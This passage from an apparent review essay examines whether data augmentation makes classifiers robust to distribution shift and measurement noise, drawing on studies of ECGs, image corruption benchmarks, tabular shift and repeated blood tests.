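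*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines classifiers that had learned to use demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Removing these shortcuts reduced the fairness gap on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from a different distribution. The study did not test generated images, so it does not contradict Ktena and colleagues' results, but it shows that fairness has to be measured again at each new site.

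### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time. In *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiograms*, Raghu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) tested several augmentations on eight diagnostic tasks, using data from one American hospital and a public collection. The datasets ranged in size from 4,051 patients for measures of blood flow to 705,057 for two heart conditions. In most experiments, they drew small training sets to see whether augmentation could compensate for a lack of data.

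The methods included time masking, which blanks out part of the recording, and SpecAugment, which blanks out random time windows and frequency bands. Raghu and colleagues also developed TaskAug, which learns how often and how strongly to apply six transformations, including noise, scaling and time warping. It adjusts them to minimise the loss on real validation recordings. These are the average AUCs with 1,000 ECGs for training and validation:

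| Task | No augmentation | SpecAugment | Time masking | SMOTE | TaskAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 0.726 | 0.779 | 0.728 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.828 |
| Heart attack | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| Hypertrophy (broad category) | 0.843 | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.804 | 0.837 |
| ST/T changes | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
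| Conduction disturbance | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.826 | 0.831 |

SpecAugment had the second-best result for right ventricular hypertrophy but the worst for atrial fibrillation, and no method helped with the broad category of hypertrophy. The averages are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 0.027, and TaskAug's gain for heart attacks is the only statistically significant improvement in the table. The gains shrank with more training data. For high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs, TaskAug raised the AUC from 0.667 to 0.679 with 1,000 ECGs and from 0.744 to 0.751 with the full dataset.

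Raghu and colleagues split the ECGs by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The study shows which augmentations help when training data are scarce. Because both sets always came from the same source, it doesn't show whether those augmentations help on ECGs from another hospital's machines.

### How augmentation can remove a diagnostic sign

An augmentation destroys information if it changes a feature that distinguishes the classes but keeps the label. The characteristic sign of atrial fibrillation, for example, is irregular intervals between heartbeats. Suppose a healthy person's heart beats every 0.8 seconds. Time warping stretches some parts of the recording and compresses others, so the intervals might become 0.70, 0.95 and 0.78 seconds. The copy looks irregular but is still labeled "no atrial fibrillation". If training includes many such copies, irregular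 intervals become common in both classes, and the network learns to give them less weight.

Raghu and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the settings TaskAug learned. It warped recordings without atrial fibrillation less than those with it, presumably because strong warping would have made healthy recordings look diseased. Allowing a different strength for each class also improved the AUC. In the COVID-19 simulation, class-dependent noise could have revealed the diagnosis. TaskAug is partly protected against this because it chooses its settings by the loss on unaltered recordings, where a clue created by the augmentation would not help.

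The lower AUC with SpecAugment for atrial fibrillation may have a similar cause, since blanking out parts of a signal can remove details that doctors rely on. But the drop from 0.798 to 0.772 is not large relative to the standard errors of 0.014 and 0.021, so it could also be due to chance.

Colour can also carry diagnostic information, and the SPECTRA researchers warn that colour augmentation may suppress it. Conventional normalisation carries a related risk. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that it shifts embeddings even in foundation models that are robust to stain variation, which suggests that it alters more than colour.

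After SPECTRA training, performance on a set of cancer images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Each site code in the collection refers to one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can guess the cancer from image features specific to the institution. The researchers could not tell whether the models had stopped using this shortcut, which would be desirable, or had lost real biological information. A test on the same types of cancer from new hospitals could help, because the shortcut would not work there.

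### Simulated corruption and internal tests

Some imaging studies report robustness without testing on images from another site. Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, trained networks on 1,300 images of skin lesions. Their method rotates, stretches or shifts each image until a classifier gets it wrong, then reduces the distortion slightly and adds the result to the training data. On test images with random distortions of the same general type, one network was 65% accurate without augmentation, 70% with ordinary random augmentation and 79% with this method. This shows resistance to simulated distortion, which is useful if clinicians hold the camera at different angles, but it is little evidence of robustness to a new camera or a different group of patients.

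*Improving skin cancer detection by Raman spectroscopy using convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Lui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limits of internal tests. Raman spectroscopy shines a laser on the skin and measures the scattered light, whose spectrum depends on the molecules present. The researchers had spectra of 731 lesions from 644 patients, all measured with the same custom-built device. In each of 56 random splits, they trained on 70% of the lesions and tested on 20%.

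They augmented the training spectra with random noise, small shifts along the spectrum, mixtures of two spectra from the same class, and 10,000 spectra from a generative adversarial network. These are the average AUCs on unaltered test spectra:

| Training data | Neural network | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spectra | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.525 |
| Original, with noise, shifts and mixtures | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.875 |
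| Generated spectra only | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.813 |
| Original, with all four augmentations | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.897 |

The neural network benefited only from the generated spectra. The huge gain for logistic regression reflects the weakness of that baseline more than the value of the augmentation. Each spectrum has 619 values, but there were only 512 training spectra, so unregularised logistic regression could fit them perfectly and still fail on new ones. A ridge penalty might have produced much of the gain without synthetic data.

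Zhao and colleagues also added noise and shifts to the test spectra. Models trained without augmentation tolerated noise of up to 2.5% of the highest peak, or a shift of one pixel, before their performance declined. Models trained with augmentation tolerated considerably more. But the test noise and shifts came from the same formulas as those in training. A different spectrometer might also vary in sensitivity along the spectrum, which would change the relative heights of the peaks in a way that noise and shifts don't imitate.

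The study probably overstates its certainty, even as an internal test. The researchers split the data by lesion, so lesions from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They report *p* < 0.0001 for the gain from augmentation, but the test treats the 56 splits as independent when they all reuse the same 731 lesions. Running more splits would lower the *p*-value without adding data from new patients or a second device.

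## Tests on perturbations absent from training

Many of the experiments described so far used the same kind of noise in training and testing. A stricter test is to train a classifier with one kind of perturbation and test it on another. If accuracy still improves, the classifier has learned more than how to handle the noise used in training.

Most of these tests use photographs, because software can corrupt a photograph in many ways without changing what it shows. The two standard benchmarks are ImageNet-C, with photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C, with small photographs in 10 classes. Both apply 15 main types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity.

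### From one corruption to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on distorted photographs in 16 classes. Each network did better than human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to the chance level of 6% on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, including one of these two noises, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the other, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise directly.

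Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) later reported more encouraging results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They added Gaussian noise to half of the training photographs and left the rest unaltered. Accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed. They point out that their noise was far weaker than that of Geirhos and colleagues. The size of the noise was crucial, but they chose it by comparing results on the benchmark itself, which a developer without corrupted photographs could not have done.

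Noise training can also make some corruptions worse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), the explanation is spatial frequency. Noise differs from pixel to pixel, so much of it is fine detail, or high frequency. Fog and low contrast change large areas together, which is low frequency. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
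|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 86% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 86% |

The network trained with noise ignored fine detail and relied more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. It therefore lost 18 and 25 points on these two perturbations, despite an average gain of 6 points. Training with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, avoided these losses even without brightness and contrast changes, which the researchers had removed because the benchmark contains them.

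Frequency does not fully explain whether robustness carries over to a new perturbation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, so matching this one statistic was not enough to imitate fog.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a more general predictor. They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. They recorded how each transformation and corruption changed the internal features of a separate network, then used these changes to measure the distance from each corruption to the closest of 100,000 transformations sampled from a combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. A corruption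 left out of training may therefore still resemble the transformations used in training. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph closely resembles motion blur.

They also built a new version of ImageNet-C from ten corruptions unlike the original ones, with severities chosen so that standard training had about the same error on both. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off that error:

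| Method | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of several transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Noise in patches lost nearly all of its advantage, while the two broader methods kept more than half of theirs. One training set can cover many corruptions, because only a small share of the images has to resemble the test corruption. In one experiment with a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

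According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation remains a dominant approach to corrupted images. Researchers still study networks trained on one distortion and tested on many, as in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

### Validation data

The strength of an augmentation has to come from somewhere, usually from results on validation data. Hanselle and colleagues measured how much depends on that choice. They trained networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on 19 types of corruption at the middle severity. The types form four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. For each training method they tried eight settings, and then chose among the trained networks using one of three kinds of validation data:

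- unaltered photographs;
- photographs with corruptions from the three groups other than the tested one;
- photographs with corruptions from the tested group itself, which a developer would not normally have.

Worst-case training, in the table below, uses the pessimistic loss over small shifts of each image. These are the average errors on corrupted photographs:

| Training method | Chosen on unaltered photographs | Chosen on other corruption groups | Chosen on the tested group |
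|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Worst-case training | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Best single method, also chosen on the validation data | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Best combination, also chosen on the validation data | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

Each row uses the same candidate networks, so differences within a row come only from how the network was selected. Gaussian noise gave practically no benefit when the network was selected on unaltered photographs. When it was selected on other corruptions, the noise reduced the error by 2.7 points, about two thirds of the 4.2 points possible if the tested group was known. Strong noise lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, so selecting on them favours settings too weak to help.

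Worst-case training reduced the error by 5.6 points even when its strength was chosen using unaltered photographs. But this figure assumes that the developer had already chosen worst-case training. When the method was also chosen using unaltered photographs, the error was 24.4%, barely lower than with ordinary training.

The same is true of combinations of methods. In a separate experiment, Hanselle and colleagues retrained selected combinations five times, with strengths chosen on unaltered photographs. Error fell from 24.6% with ordinary training to 20.0% with worst-case training and 16.2% with all five methods together (the four above and one that reweights examples by their loss). The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.158 to 0.035. Unaltered photographs were therefore adequate for setting the strengths of a good combination, although they were a poor guide to which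 combination to use. Mixup, worst-case training and label smoothing together did about as well as all five methods, so adding more methods did not always help.

The validation corruptions did not have to resemble the tested ones. The next table breaks down the results for the best combination, averaged over three repetitions:

| Tested group | Chosen on unaltered photographs | Chosen on other corruption groups | Chosen on the tested group |
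|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital effects | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

Validating on blur, weather and digital effects more than halved the error on noise. The benefit for weather and digital effects was small, and in one of the three repetitions, validating on unaltered photographs worked slightly better for both groups.

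The test corruptions include Gaussian noise and three related kinds, so part of the test matched the training with Gaussian noise, even when noise played no part in the selection. However, Hanselle and colleagues used validation photographs without corruptions to limit the range of noise strengths in advance. By their formula, the strongest noise they allowed was at most about a quarter of the maximum that Yin and colleagues used on the same photographs. A wider range might have helped noise training more.

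Across the combinations, worst-case training reduced the error on 15 types of corruption but raised it by 6.2 points on low contrast and 2.6 points on fog, the two corruptions on which Yin and colleagues found large losses from noise training. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training, a form of worst-case training, lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Their result was probably worse because the adversarial training was stronger. The adversarially trained network was 15 points less accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered photographs, a loss that Hanselle and colleagues would have ruled out.

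### A preference model that needed no shifted data

Hanselle and colleagues got a different result with a reward model for human preferences. They trained it on about 30,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and tested it on about 42,000 pairs compared for harmlessness. Ordinary training had an error of 49.0%, hardly better than guessing. Training with Gaussian noise cut the error to 38.6% when the noise strength was chosen using harmlessness comparisons, and choosing it using other helpfulness comparisons worked almost as well, with an error of 38.8%.

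The choice of strengths may explain this result. No method beat ordinary training on the helpfulness validation data, so Hanselle and colleagues allowed any strength that raised the validation loss by at most 5%, and dropped those too weak to have a measurable effect. In effect, they accepted in advance a small loss on familiar data in return for possible robustness. The weakest noise they tried on the reward model moved an input about a third of the typical distance between two inputs, while the strongest in the photograph experiment moved it about 6% of that distance. Every candidate for the reward model therefore included substantial noise.

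Knowing which method to use still mattered. When both the method and its strength were chosen using only helpfulness comparisons, the best single method had an error of 48.0% and the best combination 47.4%. With harmlessness comparisons, the combination's error was 32.1%. The shift was also milder than it may seem, because the reward model was a small network on top of a larger one that converts text into numbers, and the larger network had already trained on data from the same collection.

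### Shifts between populations in tables

Tabular datasets rarely come with a standard set of corruptions to test on, but their data do come from different populations. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembled 15 tasks in which the test cases come from a different group than the training cases. One task is to predict whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and its test patients were admitted by a different route than its training patients. A well-tuned ensemble of boosted trees was 6 percentage points less accurate on the new group. Across all tasks, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1 to 34 points.

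In a comparison of 19 methods, including several designed for distribution shift, none consistently beat boosted trees. The specialised methods often narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new groups, but mainly by doing worse on the familiar one. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 76% on the familiar group and from 74% to 73% on the new one, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 even though accuracy has fallen on both.

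Accuracy on familiar groups correlated strongly with accuracy on new groups (0.81), and Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving the first is likely to improve the second. But the correlation pools very different tasks, so part of it reflects that some tasks are harder than others. The size of the gap between the two accuracies also correlated (0.71) with how much the share of positive cases changed, a change that training with measurement noise does not address.

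TableShift does not directly test either remedy, because none of its methods trained on noisy copies or on ranges of feature values. The closest were a form of mixup and several methods that minimise the loss under an unfavourable reweighting of the data. Gardner and colleagues also tuned every method on the training population, and Gaussian noise gave almost no benefit on CIFAR-10-C when tuned that way. In ten of the tasks the training data contain several groups, so a developer could test noise training on tables more fairly by holding out one group for tuning, much as Hanselle and colleagues held out groups of corruptions.

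Whether noise tuned on one shifted population helps on another is still an open question for tables, and newer studies mostly address other questions. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method consistently beat earlier ones under real shifts. The method learns new features, reweights records and aligns the training and test distributions, and the alignment appears to require data from the new population. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tests a pretrained tabular model on three TableShift tasks and six other shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers the detection of harmful shifts, and its test data include heart patients from a different hospital and census records from different states.

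### Losses for particular classes

An average over classes can hide losses just as an average over corruptions can. If augmentation raises accuracy by 2 points in nine of ten equally common classes and lowers it by 8 points in the tenth, the average still rises by 1 point. According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found this kind of class dependence on ImageNet with random cropping and colour changes, two of the most common augmentations. The 2023 paper extends the analysis to methods that blend images, such as mixup.

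A plausible cause is that a transformation preserves some classes better than others, as time warping does with electrocardiograms. But some of the measured losses may be less serious than they look, because a photograph can show objects from two classes and have only one label. A network that switches from one correct answer to the other is then counted as wrong.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures augmentation's uneven effect across classes by the difference in accuracy between the best and worst class. Augmentation increases this difference, but the paper's training method made the increase smaller, so some of the harm is avoidable. For a medical test with two classes, the equivalent check is to report accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients.

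### A test protocol

The four tests below combine these findings into a proposed protocol for a classifier of blood tests. Each test compares it with an ordinary classifier of the same type, tuned with the same effort. Simulated noise should be the same size for sick and healthy patients, so that it cannot reveal the diagnosis.

1. **Several noise sizes.** Test on the measured values and then with noise at half, equal to and double the assumed coefficient of variation. The measured values show what the remedy costs, and the other sizes show what happens if the assumption was wrong. Researchers disagree about how to train for this. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies the noise size because networks can memorise a fixed one and then cope poorly with other noise. Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, got better results on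 corruptions other than noise with one well-chosen size (47.1%) than with a mixture (45.2%).

2. **An unseen noise type.** If training used independent Gaussian noise, test on errors with a different structure. One example is dilution, which lowers many blood values together; another is an occasional gross error in a single value. Mintun and colleagues recommend separate, dissimilar sets of corruptions for validation and testing. A developer could therefore choose the training noise by its results on gross errors and keep dilution for the final test.

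3. **A systematic offset.** Raise one feature by 5% for every patient, as a miscalibrated instrument might, and repeat this for each important feature. The AUC may hardly move, so the report should include calibration and the share of patients whom the classifier calls positive. It should also show the result after correcting the offset.

4. **An external site.** Test once, at the end, on patients from a hospital that contributed nothing to training or tuning. If a second outside hospital is available, its data can serve for validation. The share of sick patients will probably differ between hospitals, and overall accuracy can change for that reason alone. Accuracy among sick patients, accuracy among healthy patients and calibration make it easier to tell such a change from a failure to cope with the new hospital's measurements.

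## What repeated measurements of real patients show

A second blood sample from the same patient tests a classifier without any assumptions about the noise. The differences between the two samples reflect how much the patient's values really vary and which ones vary together, and the percentages of white-cell types still add up to 100. If another laboratory measures the second sample, the differences also include any offset between the laboratories. The exchangeability argument implies that average accuracy on new patients should be the same for both samples, so the main question is how often individual predictions change.

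### A steroid score measured three times

Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, tested a support vector machine on repeated measurements of real patients. The classifier uses measurements of seven steroid hormones to produce a score for the probability of primary aldosteronism, a disease in which the adrenal glands produce too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure.

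Repeated measurements of pooled control plasma showed the analytical variation. The score had an average CV of 2.5%, compared with 12.0% for the seven steroids. To look for an offset, two laboratories measured the same 47 specimens, and their scores agreed closely with negligible bias. Finally, 77 patients each gave three samples on different days, which added biological variation:

| Measure | CV across a patient's three samples | Confidence interval |
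|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 7% | 5–9% |
| 18-hydroxycortisol | 25% | 21–28% |
| 18-oxocortisol | 36% | 29–43% |
| Aldosterone | 38% | 32–42% |
| Ratio of aldosterone to renin | 46% | 38–55% |

A noise model based only on control plasma would greatly underestimate the variation in these patients' measurements. The score still varied far less than the hormones, whereas the performance of standard classifiers collapsed in the COVID-19 simulation.

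This is partly because combining features can average out their noise. If seven hormones each fluctuated independently by 30%, a score that weighted them equally would fluctuate by 30%/√7, or 11%. If their fluctuations had a correlation of 0.5, the score would fluctuate by 23%. Combining features can also add noise. The ratio of aldosterone to renin, which doctors commonly use for screening, varied more than aldosterone alone because renin fluctuates too.

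However, comparing CVs makes the score look more stable than it is, because the CV of a probability depends on how it is expressed. Suppose a patient's scores vary around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is a CV of 2%. If the same results are expressed as the probability of not having the disease, they vary around 0.05 and the CV is 40%. A more useful comparison is between the variation within patients and the difference between sick and healthy patients. In Zhang, Pamporaki and colleagues (2026), *Advanced machine learning-based screening for primary aldosteronism*, average aldosterone was nearly three times as high in patients with the disease as in those without it, so aldosterone can vary by 38% within a patient and still help distinguish them.

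The CV also does not measure how often a diagnosis flips. Suppose the score has a CV of 7% and the threshold for a positive result is 0.5. If a patient's scores average 0.80, they will almost never fall below the threshold. If they average 0.52, the standard deviation is 0.036, so 29% of samples fall below the threshold and two samples give different diagnoses 41% of the time. The flip rate among the 77 patients therefore depends on how many of them had scores near the threshold, which the average CV does not measure.

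A steady score is useful only if it also distinguishes the classes. Zhang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same classifier on 770 patients from a later study, where it had an AUC of 0.917. Its scores were therefore not steady just because everyone received a similar one.

### Changes in medication and sampling

Zhang and colleagues also compared blood samples taken from 200 patients before and after they stopped taking blood-pressure drugs that can affect the test. This systematic change in measurement conditions affected classifiers differently depending on the features they used. Classifiers that used steroids and potassium performed about equally well on both sets of samples. Two of the three that also used renin, a kidney enzyme strongly affected by these drugs, did significantly worse on the samples taken while patients were still on the drugs.

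The simplest remedy was to leave out renin. In a separate test on 179 patients, six classifiers without it had an average AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.945 for six that could use it. By choosing less sensitive features, the researchers avoided having to simulate the effect of the drugs.

Their training data could be used to test noise augmentation. When patients in one of the two training cohorts had given several samples after stopping the drugs, the researchers averaged them, but they intend the classifiers for screening with a single sample. If aldosterone varies independently by 38% from day to day, the average of two samples varies by only 27%, so the averaged training data are less noisy than the single samples used in screening. Theory predicts that adding noise can help in this situation. One could add simulated noise to the averages or train on the separate samples, which already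 contain noise of the right size and correlations. Comparing the two approaches on held-out patients with several samples would show whether the simulated noise is good enough.

### A simulated offset in sepsis records

Studies that use real patient records may still simulate the perturbations. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues (2025) simulated systematic offsets in existing laboratory results. They trained a support vector machine to distinguish 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory conditions from 104 outpatients, using blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation.

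They then shifted white-cell counts, platelet counts and sedimentation rates by up to 7.7%, 6.7% and 31.6% respectively, all acceptable under laboratory standards. The AUC was 0.906 on the original data (95% confidence interval 0.806 to 0.987). The lowest AUC across 26 conditions was 0.878 (0.759 to 0.966), with a combination of shifts. None of the differences was statistically significant.

That does not show that the classifier is robust. The intervals are so wide that, judging by the usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, the test probably included only about a fifth of the 211 people. A test that small can easily miss a real loss. Suppose the observed drop of 0.028 had a standard error of 0.02. The 95% interval for the change would then run from a loss of 0.067 to a gain of 0.011, which includes both no change and a serious loss. To show robustness, researchers would have to decide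 in advance how large a loss is tolerable and show that the whole interval stays within that limit. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), criticises medical studies for comparing models on small datasets without reporting the uncertainty.

The AUC is also a poor measure of the harm from an offset, which can move many patients across the threshold while largely preserving their order. The results also depend on the choice of patients, because outpatients are easier to distinguish from people on inflammatory wards than emergency department patients with sepsis are from those without it.

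Differences between measuring methods can be much larger than the shifts in this simulation. Laboratories report D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, in two kinds of unit that differ by a factor of about two. Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues (2025) write in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine* that nobody can convert between them reliably without knowing the unit and the calibration of the test. Training with noise of a few percent would not prepare a classifier for such a difference.

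### Repeat electrocardiograms

Electrocardiograms are easy to repeat, and several studies have compared computer readings of repeated recordings. In *Computer treason*, Spodick and Bishop (1997) found gross differences between readings of recordings made one minute apart in 36 of 92 unselected pairs (39%). The figure of 4 in 10 that Campagner and colleagues cite comes from this study.

A simulation from the same year suggested that computer diagnoses are far more stable. *Effect of electrode positioning on ECG interpretation by computer* (1997) used detailed electrical maps of the chests of 746 people to work out what displaced electrodes would have recorded. Moving the chest electrodes up or down changed the diagnosis substantially in at most 6% of cases, and moving them sideways did so in fewer than 1.5%. The two studies used different criteria, and perhaps different programs, so their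 percentages are not directly comparable. A simulation of electrode position also cannot include changes that occur when the electrodes stay in place, such as those from breathing or electrical noise.

Schijvenaars attributed the instability of such programs mainly to the fixed thresholds in their hand-written rules. Modern neural networks do not use such rules, but their readings can still be unstable.

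In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* (2026), Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues tested a commercial program that rates the risk of atrial fibrillation at four levels. They compared two recordings made within four minutes from each of 149 patients. The risk level changed in 76 patients (51%), but by more than one level in only seven. The program gave the same results when they reanalysed 60 stored recordings, so the changes came from the recordings and not from randomness in the program.

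They also recorded 30 people under altered conditions and compared each result with a standard recording. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily:

| Second recording | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions, about 15 minutes later | 0.47 | 0.07–0.77 |
| Deep breathing | 0.59 | 0.35–0.76 |
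| Hand gripping, which adds muscle noise | 0.55 | 0.28–0.73 |
| Electrical interference | 0.51 | 0.22–0.72 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space higher | 0.47 | 0.11–0.75 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space lower | 0.33 | 0.02–0.59 |

In a study of 30 people by Hamada and colleagues, moving the chest electrodes up gave the same agreement in estimated risk as repeating the standard recording, and none of the three kinds of noise did worse than the repeat. They conclude that moving the electrodes affects the estimated risk, but the study is too small to separate the effects of electrode position or noise from ordinary variation. Without the standard repeat, one might have blamed the noise or the electrodes for all the disagreement.

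*Reliability of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography* (2025), a much larger study, found better agreement for a different task. It covers 1,118,263 pairs of recordings made within 30 days of each other, typically one day apart. Six neural networks each screened for one structural heart disorder, and an ensemble combined their outputs to screen for any of several disorders. For outpatients, the ensemble's yes-or-no results matched in 89% to 92% of pairs, a flip rate of 8% to 11%. Over all pairs, its kappa was 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for the individual networks. Combining predictions may have averaged out some noise, but the ensemble also screened for any of several disorders rather than one, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

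Large changes in predicted probability were more common when patients were in hospital. Compared with two outpatient recordings, the odds of a change of more than 0.5 were 1.6 times as high if one recording was inpatient and 1.9 times as high if both were. Some of these changes may be correct responses to illness or treatment, which are harder to rule out over 30 days than over four minutes.

The variation also matters for numeric predictions. *Short-term Repeatability of Artificial Intelligence Estimated Electrocardiographic Age* (2025) examines a program that estimates age from the heart's electrical activity, as a possible marker of cardiovascular risk. In 58 people measured on two visits one to two weeks apart, the standard error of measurement was 2.6 years. Two estimates for the same person can therefore differ by about seven years through measurement variation alone.

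### Using variation when reading a recording

None of these studies of repeated samples or recordings compares ordinary training with data augmentation or imprecise-data training. The closest experiment, in Schijvenaars's thesis, used variants of a recording when the program analyzed it, not when developers built the program.

For each electrocardiogram, the program classified every heartbeat separately, as well as ten simulated versions with the chest electrodes up to 5 cm too high or too low. Schijvenaars then combined the readings, for example by taking the median. Among 94,010 recordings, 3,170 had at least one combined reading that differed greatly from the original. A cardiologist reviewed 182 of these for signs of a heart attack. On these, the original readings were 31% accurate, the median over simulated electrode positions was 67% accurate, and the median over real heartbeats was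 69% accurate.

In this case, simulated variation worked about as well as real variation. The improvement applies only to the small share of recordings on which the methods disagreed, and it relies on one cardiologist's judgement. With the simulated electrode positions, 115 readings improved and 49 got worse.

The variants also helped identify unreliable readings. In another set of 198 recordings, the program detected 83% of the heart attacks that cardiologists recognised and correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. For the 114 recordings whose reading stayed the same across all heartbeats and simulated positions, these figures were 97% and 100%. In a different set of patients, whose true diagnoses were taken from discharge letters, the detection rate for heart attacks stayed at 73% even for stable recordings. Some heart attacks may leave no clear sign in the electrocardiogram, so a stable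 reading can still be wrong.

### Where estimates of variation come from

Few developers have repeated samples from their own patients, so most take coefficients of variation (CVs) from published studies. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) maintains a database of these estimates. Projects such as the European Biological Variation Study (EuBIVAS) also provide data on particular substances.

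Hospitals can also estimate the variation from their routine records. In *Refining within-subject biological variation estimation using routine laboratory data*, Røys, Viste and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratio between consecutive results from the same patient. If both results vary independently by the same small amount, the standard deviation of these ratios is √2 times the total CV. For albumin, a blood protein, the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.052, so the total CV was 3.7%. Removing the analytical CV of 1.8% left a biological CV of 3.2%.

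They compared these estimates with those from 30 healthy volunteers who gave blood weekly for ten weeks:

| Substance | Biological CV from routine records | Biological CV in volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Cortisol (men) | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| 11-deoxycortisol (men) | 42.6% | 50.0% |

The routine estimates were higher for most substances, probably because hospitals control sampling conditions less strictly. Cortisol levels, for example, change a lot over the day, so even small differences in sampling time matter. The confidence intervals for albumin do not overlap (3.2–3.3% and 2.1–2.6%), although Røys and colleagues describe the two sets of estimates as having overlapping intervals.

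A classifier that will run on routine samples must tolerate the extra variation from timing and handling. Volunteer studies deliberately keep that variation small and leave out people whose illness or treatment makes their values less stable. Routine records do not fully solve this problem, because the method is designed to isolate a central group of ordinary changes and exclude those caused by disease. This is sensible for estimating normal variation, but the result describes patients in a fairly steady condition.

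### The EFLM checklist

Carobene and colleagues wrote their checklist for an EFLM committee, as an addition to an existing checklist for medical AI. It asks researchers to report the analytical variation, the within-subject variation and the variation between people for each substance, and to explain how these influenced the model. Studies that use data augmentation should also state:

- which variables they perturbed and what share of the data they augmented;
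- what distribution they assumed for the noise, and where its parameters came from;
- how they kept augmented records out of external validation.

Meeting these requirements would have exposed several of the problems in the COVID-19 simulation, including the unclear origin of some CVs. The checklist also requires details of instruments, units and calibration, which help reveal offsets between laboratories.

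Carobene and colleagues are less clear about how large the noise should be. They recommend analytical variation for perturbing single measurements, and say that within-subject biological variation is better for simulating how a person's values change over time. Elsewhere they recommend augmentation that reflects both. Analytical noise is enough to test whether a classifier would give the same result if the laboratory measured the same tube again, but testing whether the result would hold for a new sample taken the next day also requires biological variation.

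The checklist includes repeated measurements as one way to make models more robust. Researchers are asked to report how many measurements per person their validation data contain, but not specifically how often a classifier's prediction changes between measurements.
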